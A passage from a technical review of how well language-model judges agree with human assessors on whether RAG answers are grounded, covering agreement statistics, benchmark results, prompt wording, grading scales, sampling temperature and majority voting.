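| Tau for single answers (one system on one topic) | 0.47 to 0.54 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Tau for whole systems | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 |

In each cell, the lower tau is for precision and the higher is for recall. When the assessors labeled sentences from scratch, they and GPT-4o disagreed on 44% of them but ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

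This is possible because each system's score averages many labels, about 150 per system. GPT-4o's lenient labels raised the average score over all sentences from 0.53 to 0.64, but if every system gains the same amount, their order doesn't change. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out within each average.

How often a judge ranks two systems in the same order as people depends on how far apart the systems are. Suppose the judge uses two labels, has a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 73.5% for every system, and makes independent errors. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is then 0.48, so a gap of 20 percentage points in the human scores shrinks to 9.6 points on average. With 150 labels per system, random judging errors add noise to the gap with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The judge would therefore rank the two systems as people do about 97%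 of the time. This falls to about 83% for a gap of 10 points and about 68% for a gap of 5 points, compared with 50% for guessing.

A high tau across 45 quite different systems is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose between two versions of the same chatbot. Tau also doesn't measure whether the scores themselves are right.

The calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rate for every system, but results from the following year suggest that this assumption can be wrong. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives support scores from NIST assessors and from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 17 longer questions. For the 55 submissions with both scores, the two rankings by weighted recall have a tau of about 0.84, and the same five submissions are at the top of both.

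However, GPT-OSS 120B gave every submission a higher recall than the assessors did, by amounts that ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. The submission that gained most went from 0.48 to 0.79 and from 17th place to 6th. (The paper also reports kappas, none above 0.21, but these are for judging whether a passage is relevant to a question, which is a different task.)

Other automatic judging methods at TREC produce similar correlations. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites tau values between 0.73 and 0.90 for models that check answers against a list of important facts.

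### When people see the judge's label first

Agreement on single sentences rose from 56% to 72% when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label. One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion already seen. An assessor who can't decide between partial and no support may keep GPT-4o's label.

The label could also have helped the assessors by prompting them to look again for evidence they had overlooked. Or the 14 post-editing topics may have been easier than the other 22. Because no topic appeared in both conditions, the study can't separate these explanations.

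Sentences that GPT-4o called partially supported and the assessor called unsupported fell from 15.1% to 8.5% of the total, while those that GPT-4o called fully supported and the assessor called unsupported went from 5.9% to 6.3%. If the labels had mostly helped assessors find evidence they had missed, disagreements between "fully supported" and "unsupported" should have become rarer too. The pattern fits anchoring better, with assessors going along with GPT-4o on close calls but still overruling it when they saw a clear mistake. However, the change of topics could have produced the same pattern.

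For this reason, the 72% shouldn't count as a measure of how well GPT-4o matches independent human labels. A fairer test of anchoring would give the same sentences to two groups of assessors and show the model's label to only one of them.

Post-editing raised agreement on labels and on single answers, but the correlation between system rankings fell. With 14 topics instead of 22, each system had only about 93 labels, so its average was noisier. The change of topics may also have lowered the correlation.

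### Re-assessing the disagreements

To see which label was right when GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled about 15 such cases per topic, 537 in all, and had an independent person label them from scratch.

| | From-scratch topics | Post-editing topics |
|---|---|---|
| Independent label matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Independent label matched the NIST assessor | 31% | 37% |
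| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Kappa with the NIST assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The independent person sided with GPT-4o more often in both conditions. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors.

The sample contains only cases in which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so these kappas don't measure overall agreement. The kappa between GPT-4o and the assessors must be below zero in this sample, although it is 0.33 over all the from-scratch sentences. The sample also leaves out every case in which GPT-4o and the assessor made the same mistake.

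We can roughly estimate agreement on the full set by assuming that the independent person would have accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. For the from-scratch topics, that person would match GPT-4o on about 78% of all sentences (the 56% on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, plus 51% of the other 44%) and the assessors on about 70%. These figures are only approximate because the assumption favors both GPT-4o and the assessors, and because the sample took the same number of disagreements from each topic.

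The result may also partly reflect the independent person's leniency. That person labeled half of the sampled sentences as fully supported, while the assessors had labeled 47% of them as having no support. GPT-4o tended to assign more support than the assessors did, so a lenient reader would match it more often even on sentences where careful people could disagree. A panel of independent readers would have given stronger evidence.

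Thakur and colleagues found clear mistakes by both the human assessors and GPT-4o. Some assessors missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seemed to rate sentences as fully supported based on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked the last part of a sentence and rated the whole sentence as fully supported. It also sometimes rated a sentence as partially supported when the passage shared only a theme with it.

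### High agreement on balanced samples

Some newer judges have scored much higher than GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each read the claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date, and decided whether this material supported it.

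Two annotators labelled separate samples, after first agreeing on 87.8% of 49 claims that both had labelled.

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash had labelled about half of the claims in each sample unsupported. In the full collection, the judges labelled 3.7% to 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject. Balancing the sample makes it harder for a judge to score well by passing every claim, so 95% is a strong result. But it also makes it hard to work out how many unsupported claims the judge misses in practice.

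Annotator 2's sample contained 51 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had rejected and 50 that it had passed. Of the rejected claims, 46 were unsupported. All the passed claims were supported, so the model's specificity looks perfect.

Gemini 3 Flash rejects about 5% of claims in the full collection. Out of 1,000 claims, it would reject about 50, of which about 45 would be unsupported, and pass the other 950. If one of the 50 passed claims in the sample had been unsupported, we would expect about 19 unsupported claims among the 950. The judge would then have caught 45 of 64 unsupported claims, so that one label would lower its estimated specificity from 100% to 70%.

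The judges also disagreed about how common unsupported claims are, even though each agreed with annotator 2 on at least 90% of the sample. GPT-5.2 labelled two to three times as many claims unsupported as either of the others, mostly because it was stricter about overstatement. Annotator 1 accepted 12 of the claims that GPT-5.2 rejected. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could therefore give very different estimates of the share of a system's claims that are unsupported, although their agreement with annotator 2 differs by only one claim.

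### Results across eleven datasets

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark combines 11 sets of human-labelled claims, including RAGTruth. Its public leaderboard gives each system's balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the scores as of 15 November 2026, along with those of its own system, which combines the verdicts of three models.

| | nimble-v4-max | Clef | GauntletScore |
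|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| RAGTruth | 90.5 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| LFQA | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 67.6 | 67.3 | 76.5 |
| ExpertQA | 60.4 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

nimble-v4-max has the highest published average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. All of the top five are "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. They have overtaken Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which led when *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduced the ranking.

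General-purpose models can do about as well. Hobbs and Hinson gave one the whole document and the claim in a single prompt, and it scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims. Their combined system scored 80.0% on the same sample, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores depend far more on the dataset than on which of the best systems is used. The six highest published averages are within two points of each other, but a single system's scores can differ by 30 points between datasets. A developer therefore can't use an average of 79.5% to predict how well a system will do on their own documents. On ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%, all six systems score between 59% and 61%. The labels or the source documents are probably part of the reason such different systems score about the same.

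Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how often a judge's rejections are correct. Two of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, each passed about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose one of them checks 1,000 claims, of which 900 are supported. It would reject 99 supported claims and 67 unsupported ones, so about 60% of its rejections would be mistakes. It would also pass 33 unsupported claims.

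### Graded scores and weighted kappa

Studies that use more than two grades often report a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement more when the grades are further apart. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the grades with linear weighting, and to the square of that distance with quadratic weighting. Kappas from different studies are comparable only if they use the same weighting. For the TREC labels made from scratch, for example, kappa is 0.33 without weights, 0.43 with linear weights and 0.51 with quadratic weights.

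In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used linear weights to test a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 rated the groundedness of 39 answers from 0 to 2. The people's average rating was 1.632 and GPT-5.4's was 1.667, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

GPT-5.4 matched the human consensus on only 28 of the 39 answers, with a kappa of 0.40. The averages were still close because GPT-5.4 rated some answers too high and others too low. Farinas and colleagues repeated the comparison with another version of the chatbot and got a kappa of 0.39.

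GPT-5.4 matched the human ratings exactly on 72% of answers, but its kappa was only 0.40, partly because of the base rate. The human ratings averaged 1.632, so at least 63% of them must have been the top mark, and a judge that gave top marks freely would often be right by chance. But the base rate can't be the whole explanation, because the three people rated the same answers and their kappas with each other averaged 0.87, which shows that much better agreement was possible. With only 39 answers, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 83%.

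*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample and newer judges. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. The judges rated each text's faithfulness to the facts from 1 to 5. The scale also penalised missing facts and text in the wrong language, so it measured more than groundedness.

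The researchers labelled 540 texts and used them to tune the judge's prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then labelled another 108 to test the final prompt. They chose more bad texts than usual. In the full collection, 70% of texts got the top mark from both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but DeepSeek had given it to only 47% of the tuning sample in a first round of scoring.

| Judge | Quadratic kappa, 540 tuning texts | Quadratic kappa, 108 new texts | Exact match, 108 new texts |
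|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low reasoning effort) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

Four of the five results held up on the new texts. DeepSeek's fell sharply, even though the prompt had been tuned with that model.

Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully when given false facts, such as the wrong date for a battle. Kimi K3 rated the texts about false facts 0.05 points worse on the five-point scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro rated them 0.18 points worse, which would have suggested a much clearer effect.

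Even Kimi's small difference may come from the judge. On the texts that people had labelled, Kimi's scores were on average 0.35 points above the human ones when the facts were true and 0.16 points above when they were false. Kimi was therefore 0.19 points more lenient towards true facts, which is about four times the difference it measured. A judge can agree well with people overall and still distort a comparison if its errors are more common in one of the groups.

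### Figures from other judging tasks

Some of the largest studies of judges are about other tasks, and readers can easily mistake their results for evidence about groundedness. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers, many of them from RAG systems. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer, not with the retrieved text. In the example of the misprinted leaflet, an answer that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 would match a correct reference answer but be ungrounded, because the leaflet gives 1899.

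Han and colleagues point out that a high correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee agreement, and this applies to groundedness. A judge that always scores 0.3 points below people can have a perfect correlation with them and never give the same score. In their test, 36 of the 54 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better.

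*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the share of verdicts that matched the human ones was 0.34 to 0.41 higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 0.85 and kappa was 0.51.

Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, explains only part of it. If chance agreement were one-third, as they suggest for this benchmark, correcting the 0.85 share of matching verdicts for it would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining drop to 0.51 is probably due to the difficulty of predicting ties, since the 0.85 excludes comparisons that people called ties.

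Judges' rankings also changed between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but ranked twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Neither result is good evidence of how well the model would check a claim against a document.

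## How the prompt and the unit of judgement change the label

An agreement figure applies to a judge model and its prompt together. Changing only the prompt can change the labels a lot, especially if the new prompt has the judge rule on single sentences or claims instead of the whole answer.

### Seven prompts for one task

The clearest evidence comes from the tests behind the FACTS Grounding benchmark. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of three judges and compared the verdicts with human labels, which applied the strict rule to whole answers.

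With the simplest prompt, the judge reasons step by step and then gives one verdict on the whole answer. Another prompt is named after SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual answers. With a third, the judge labels each sentence and then gives one verdict. With a fourth, it sees one span of text at a time. With the last three, the judge writes a record for each sentence, with a label, a reason and a quotation from the source. One of these adds an instruction to be "very strict". Another follows the strict version with a second call that checks each sentence against the quotation.

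Each cell gives the false-pass rate and then the false-rejection rate. Bold marks the prompt that Jacovi and colleagues chose for each judge.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the answer | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| SimpleQA | 89% / 1% | 94% / 1% | 98% / 1% |
| Label sentences, then one verdict | **45% / 11%** | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
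| One span at a time | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
| Sentence records | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| Sentence records, strict | 34% / 35% | **56% / 5%** | **32% / 17%** |
| Strict, with a second check | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the prompt alone moved the false-pass rate from 37% to 95%. The range for GPT-4o was even wider.

The paper describes a test set of 402 answers, 87% of them supported, but its published error rates fit a set of 406, with 344 supported (85%) and 62 unsupported. This discrepancy hardly matters. However, with only 62 unsupported answers, each one that the judge wrongly passes adds 1.6 points to the false-pass rate.

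Accuracy is a poor guide to these differences. A judge that passed every answer would be right on 344 of the 406, or about 85%, and only four of the 21 combinations of judge and prompt did better. Its macro-F1 would be 46, the average of an F1 score of 92 for supported answers and zero for unsupported ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most accurate with the SimpleQA prompt, at 85.2%, but with that prompt it passed 89% of the unsupported answers.

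Jacovi and colleagues chose each judge's prompt by macro-F1. Choosing by balanced accuracy would have selected a different prompt for two of the three judges. Claude's balanced accuracy was 78.3% when it was shown one span at a time and 71.8% with the chosen prompt. It passed 13 of the 62 unsupported answers in the first case and 28 in the second. Gemini's balanced accuracy was higher with the second check, but only by 1.7 points.

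The strict instructions reduced false passes by 13 to 21 points and increased false rejections by 1 to 6 points. That looks worthwhile, but the word "strict" may not explain the change, because the strict prompt also requires a quotation that fully supports the sentence, restricts the use of world knowledge and includes an extra worked example. The second check reduced false passes further but added many more false rejections. For GPT-4o, the false-rejection rate rose from 17% to 39%. One likely reason is that the second call receives only the quotation, so a supported sentence fails if the judge quoted too little.

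A prompt that works well with one judge can be nearly useless with another. Claude had its best balanced accuracy when it was shown one span at a time, but Gemini reached only 55% with the same prompt. A developer who switches judge models therefore has to test the prompt again.

These choices also affect the published scores. On the public half of the benchmark, o1-preview scored 69% with Gemini as the judge and 50% with GPT-4o. The nine models' scores spanned 32 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 25 with Claude and 22 with Gemini. The measured gap between two models is the real gap multiplied by the judge's Youden's J. With the chosen prompts, J was 0.51 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Claude and 0.38 for Gemini, which predicts the same order.

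### A new prompt for newer judges

Google updated the benchmark in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges with the old prompt and a "slightly modified" one, whose text the paper does not include. The test used 320 answers, and the published rates imply that 252 were supported and 68 were not.

| Judge | Prompt | False passes | False rejections | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
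|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 51% | 17% | 75.9% | 65.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | new | 32% | 27% | 71.6% | 70.1% | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | old | 72% | 7% | 79.1% | 60.4% | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | new | 54% | 17% | 75.3% | 64.5% | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | old | 66% | 8% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 64.9 |
| Pass everything | – | 100% | 0% | 78.8% | 50.0% | 44.1 |

The slight modification more than halved GPT-5's false-pass rate but almost quadrupled its false-rejection rate. Its balanced accuracy improved greatly, even though its overall accuracy fell below that of a judge that passes everything.

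Cheng and colleagues chose the first two rows as the benchmark's judges because they had the highest macro-F1. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt is under half a point, which is negligible given only 68 unsupported answers. The results table lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old prompt twice, with a macro-F1 of 63.4 in one row and 54.8 in the other.

The newer judges are probably better than the first version's, even though their macro-F1 is lower, at about 65 compared with about 70. The two test sets contain different answers, and the new set seems harder. With the old prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71.5 on the first set and 56.9 on the second, and GPT-4o scored 69.7 and 59.7.

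If the error rates in the test held for every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78% from the two judges together, and a model with no grounded answers would score about 42%. Yet o3 scored 36% on the updated benchmark and o4-mini 29%. The benchmark also fails answers that do not address the request, but in the first version this lowered scores by only 1% to 5%. The judges probably reject these two models' answers more often than the test error rates imply, so it is risky to apply one set of error rates to every model.

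### Scoring claim by claim

FACTS Grounding gives each answer one label, while *Ragas* scores an answer by the share of its statements that are supported. The *Ragas* judge checks all the statements in a single call and writes a brief explanation before each yes or no.

The original check of Ragas used 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page and once without it, and two annotators decided which answer was more faithful. Ragas gave the higher score to the answer the annotators chose in 95% of pairs. ChatGPT matched the annotators in 72% of pairs when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and in 54% when asked to choose between the two answers, which is barely better than guessing.

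Splitting the answer helped this 2023 model a lot. But an answer written without the page should be easy to tell from one written with it. The check also measured only which answer scored higher, not whether a score of 0.8 or 1.0 means that an answer is grounded.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot, run in November 2026, that used three-part questions. The reference material often covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score a course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the material covers only the first two. A good answer uses the material for those two and says that it cannot answer the third.

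Mohammadi scored 20 hand-labelled responses using Ragas with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, and no cut-off separated those five from the other 15. If a score below 1 counts as "unsupported", Ragas matched the hand labels on 15 of the 20, the same number as a program that rejects every response. The same model matched 19 when given a prompt written for the task.

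According to Mohammadi, Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the material, and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Mohammadi does not consider this a flaw, since Ragas measures whether a response stays within its context. That defence is weak for the arithmetic, because Ragas defines a claim as faithful if a reader can infer it from the context, and a reader can infer a correct sum from the supplied figures. Advice and "I don't have that information" need a label for sentences that require no support, like the one in the sentence-record prompts in FACTS Grounding.

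Lowering the cut-off, however, lets more unfaithful answers pass. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a test of Ragas on 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful. With a cut-off of 0.7, Ragas flagged only 36.8% of them. At that cut-off, an answer with ten claims can contain three unsupported ones and still pass. In 38% of the misses, the model's own knowledge had overridden the source. Another 29% were selective emphasis, and 21% were faulty reasoning from supported premises. Claim scoring is badly suited to detecting selective emphasis, because every claim in a misleading selection can be supported.

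### Changing what counts as an error

After each revision of the judge's instructions, Mohammadi also compared its labels with hand labels. Each comparison covered 30 parts of answers, drawn from a new random sample.

In the first round, the judge and Mohammadi agreed on 28 of 30 parts, with a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved a correct answer with an unsupported claim attached, so Mohammadi added a separate verdict for such cases. In the next round they agreed on only 18 of 30 parts, with a kappa of 0.45. Mohammadi then wrote rules for borderline cases: advice is not a claim unless it states a fact, a close paraphrase is acceptable, and a claim stronger than the source is an error. In the third round they agreed on 20 parts, with a kappa of 0.52.

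The first set of instructions left out the hardest distinction, which made a high kappa easier to reach, so the judge did not necessarily get worse. Mohammadi was also the only annotator and attributed five of the twelve disagreements in the second round to mistakes in the hand labels.

Most of the remaining problems came from answers that made a stronger claim than the source, such as a flat "No" where the source said that many job sites prohibit bots. Other checkers have the same weakness. RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' system for checking answers against their context, can treat a hedged statement and a firm one as equivalent, according to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026). RT4CHART also tends to reject faithful answers when the context is repetitive or contradicts itself.

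Rescoring the pilot with a stronger judge changed one of its main comparisons. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku's own answers handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B's handled 44%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and the same instructions, the figures were 30% and 32%. Sonnet found an added claim in 56% of the covered parts of Haiku's answers, compared with 25% when Haiku was the judge. The original 10-point difference was only just statistically significant, so the comparison was already fragile.

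### Whole summaries or separate claims

Tamber and colleagues compared judging claim by claim with judging whole summaries on four sets of human-labelled summaries, including FaithBench and the summaries in RAGTruth. For the claim-level test, Llama 3.3 70B split each summary into claims, and the judges checked the list with the Ragas prompt. One summary-level test used the strict sentence-record prompt from FACTS Grounding, and the other used a step-by-step prompt from 2023. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

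| Judge | Claims, Ragas prompt | Summary, FACTS prompt | Summary, 2023 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

Splitting the summary raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than nine points, but GPT-4o and o3-mini did better when they judged the whole summary. A small model may need the summary split up for it, while a larger one may be able to do the splitting itself and use the surrounding text. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores differed by eight points between the two summary-level prompts, so the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the unit of judgement.

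The comparison shows that splitting an answer into claims adds a step that may not make the final label more accurate. It doesn't show that claim-level checking is worse in general, because the prompt changes along with the unit of judgement, and the FACTS prompt already has the judge go sentence by sentence.

### Human-labelled answers in the prompt

None of these prompts got any judge above 69% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, the set of summaries that automatic detectors had disagreed on. Tamber and colleagues reached 84.0% with FaithJudge, a method that puts human labels into the prompt.

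FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, each written by a different model. To judge one summary, FaithJudge shows the judge the other nine, along with the annotators' record of the unsupported passages, the related parts of the source, and the type of each error. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries and rejected 322 of 396 that contained an unwanted hallucination. In this reference's terms, its sensitivity was 86.7% and its specificity 81.3%.

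Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of labelled summaries in the prompt. As they added more, the judge caught more hallucinations but also wrongly rejected slightly more of the consistent summaries. The method did not help Llama 3.1 8B, a weak judge, which scored 60.8% with it and 60.9% with the FACTS prompt.

The examples could help by showing the judge how strict these annotators were, a benefit that should carry over to other articles. They may also reveal part of the answer, because models summarising the same article can make the same mistake, and the judge then only has to recognise an error that a person has already marked. A test that used labelled summaries of other articles as examples would separate the two effects.

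The main drawback is that people must already have labelled several answers to the same source. The method therefore suits a fixed benchmark, where each new model summarizes the same articles, but not a chatbot that answers from documents nobody has annotated. It also copies the annotators' mistakes into the prompt, and the judge can score higher by repeating them if it is tested against the same annotators' labels. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench.

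The method seems worthwhile for its intended use. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by how many of their summaries contained a hallucination of any kind. FaithJudge put six of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order to the human ranking, while an existing leaderboard based on a small trained detector reversed 16. Balanced accuracy on RAGTruth rose from 75.1% with the FACTS prompt to 85.1% with FaithJudge for descriptions of businesses, but only from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions.

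### Rewording the same instruction

The prompts described so far differ in what the judge has to do. Smaller changes to a prompt can also change the label, though most of the 2026 evidence for this comes from judging tasks other than groundedness.

*JudgeSense* has the largest test, with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw every item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also saw each wording twice, because even an identical prompt can produce different verdicts. The cost of rewording is

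agreement between identical prompts − agreement between the two wordings.

Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses, 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. None of these tasks involves judging groundedness. Judging whether a statement is true is the closest, since it also has two labels, but the judge has no source to consult.

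Judges varied widely around these averages. On the true-or-false task, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points and Magistral Small lost 14.0. The researchers left out judges that often disagreed with themselves, because such a judge has little agreement left to lose and can look insensitive to wording. Nobody independently checked that the paired wordings mean the same thing, so a few of the changed verdicts could be correct responses to a slightly different question.

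Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested a task closer to judging groundedness. GPT-4.1 read a research question and a few later astronomy abstracts, then chose one of four labels for how far the abstracts answered the question. Two reruns of the same prompt on 90 items had kappas of 0.95 and 0.91 against the original run. A reworded prompt had a kappa of 0.68. When Mao kept the definitions but replaced the label names with neutral codes, kappa fell to 0.57, and GPT-4.1 used only three of the four codes.

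The judge evidently relied partly on the connotations of the names, so "supported", "accurate" and "faithful" might produce different groundedness labels even with identical definitions. However, Mao's labels were unusually vague, and two people who applied them agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. Wording can sway a judge more when the categories are unclear.

Two smaller tests differ in how often the verdict changed with the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two judges compared pairs of answers to ten questions under two equivalent prompts, and the preferred answer changed in five of the 20 cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge labelled conversations with an old prompt and with a new one that required its reasoning before its verdict. It gave the same verdict in 275 of 299 cases (92%). Without a rerun of the old prompt, it is unclear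 how much of the other 8% comes from the new wording rather than from variation between runs.

### The grading scale

The prompt also sets the range of marks. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Both the students and the models could use fractions on every scale, so 3.7 out of 5 could carry the same information as 74 out of 100.

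The study measured agreement between the average human mark and the average model mark with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the marks are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one side consistently marks higher than the other.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
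| Answers that may repeat common myths (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall but not on every benchmark, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The students changed scale along with the models, so some of the difference may come from how people use a ten-point scale. None of the six benchmarks tests groundedness. The results justify comparing scales on one's own data, but not assuming that 0–5 is best for groundedness.

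Using fewer grades may matter more than which numbers the scale uses. When JudgeSense merged the coherence ratings into two groups, 4–5 and 1–3, the loss from rewording the prompt fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Many of the changed verdicts had moved only to a neighbouring grade. A label of supported or unsupported avoids most of those moves, but a borderline answer can still change label, and under the strict rule a single borderline claim can change the label of the whole answer.

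## Sampling temperature and repeated runs

A judge can label the same answer differently from run to run, even with the same prompt, because the model chooses each token partly at random. Developers usually respond by lowering the temperature, or by running the judge several times and taking the majority label. Both make the labels more consistent, but if a judge mislabels an item on most runs, both will usually make that error more frequent.

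### How temperature changes a two-way verdict

Before writing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, known as a logit. Suppose a judge replies with a single token, either "supported" or "unsupported", and the logits of the two are z_s and z_u. The softmax function turns them into the probability of "supported":

p = exp(z_s / T) / [exp(z_s / T) + exp(z_u / T)],

where T is the temperature. The odds of "supported", p / (1 − p), are then exp((z_s − z_u) / T). Only the difference between the two logits matters, and a lower temperature magnifies it. If p is 0.70 at a temperature of 1, it changes as follows:

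| Temperature | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "supported" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1 |

(The formula can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of 0 the software simply picks the token with the highest logit.)

This judge favours the label "supported" at every temperature, and returns it more often as the temperature falls. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the judge more accurate when the source supports the claim. When the source doesn't support the claim, the judge wrongly passes it on 70% of runs at a temperature of 1 and on every run at 0.

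### What a vote changes

If each run passes an item with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A majority of three passes the item if all three runs do, with probability p³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3p²(1 − p). These add up to 3p² − 2p³.

| One run passes the item | Two runs disagree | Majority of 3 passes it | Majority of 11 passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
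| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

If a judge has a 70% chance of labeling a supported claim correctly on a single run, a majority vote of three runs raises that chance to 78%. If the chance is only 30%, the vote lowers it to 22%. Voting makes the judge's more frequent label more likely, so it improves accuracy only if that label is correct for most of the items whose labels vary between runs.

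In a majority vote of three, a pipeline can skip the third run if the first two agree, because the third can't change the result. If each run independently returns "grounded" with probability p, the average number of runs is 2 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 2.5.

Requiring all three runs to pass an item makes the judge stricter. An unsupported claim with a 30% chance of passing a single run then passes only 2.7% of the time, but a supported claim with a 95% chance passes 86% of the time. This may suit someone who cares mostly about avoiding false passes. It does little to stop an unsupported claim with a 98% chance of passing a single run, which still passes all three 94% of the time.

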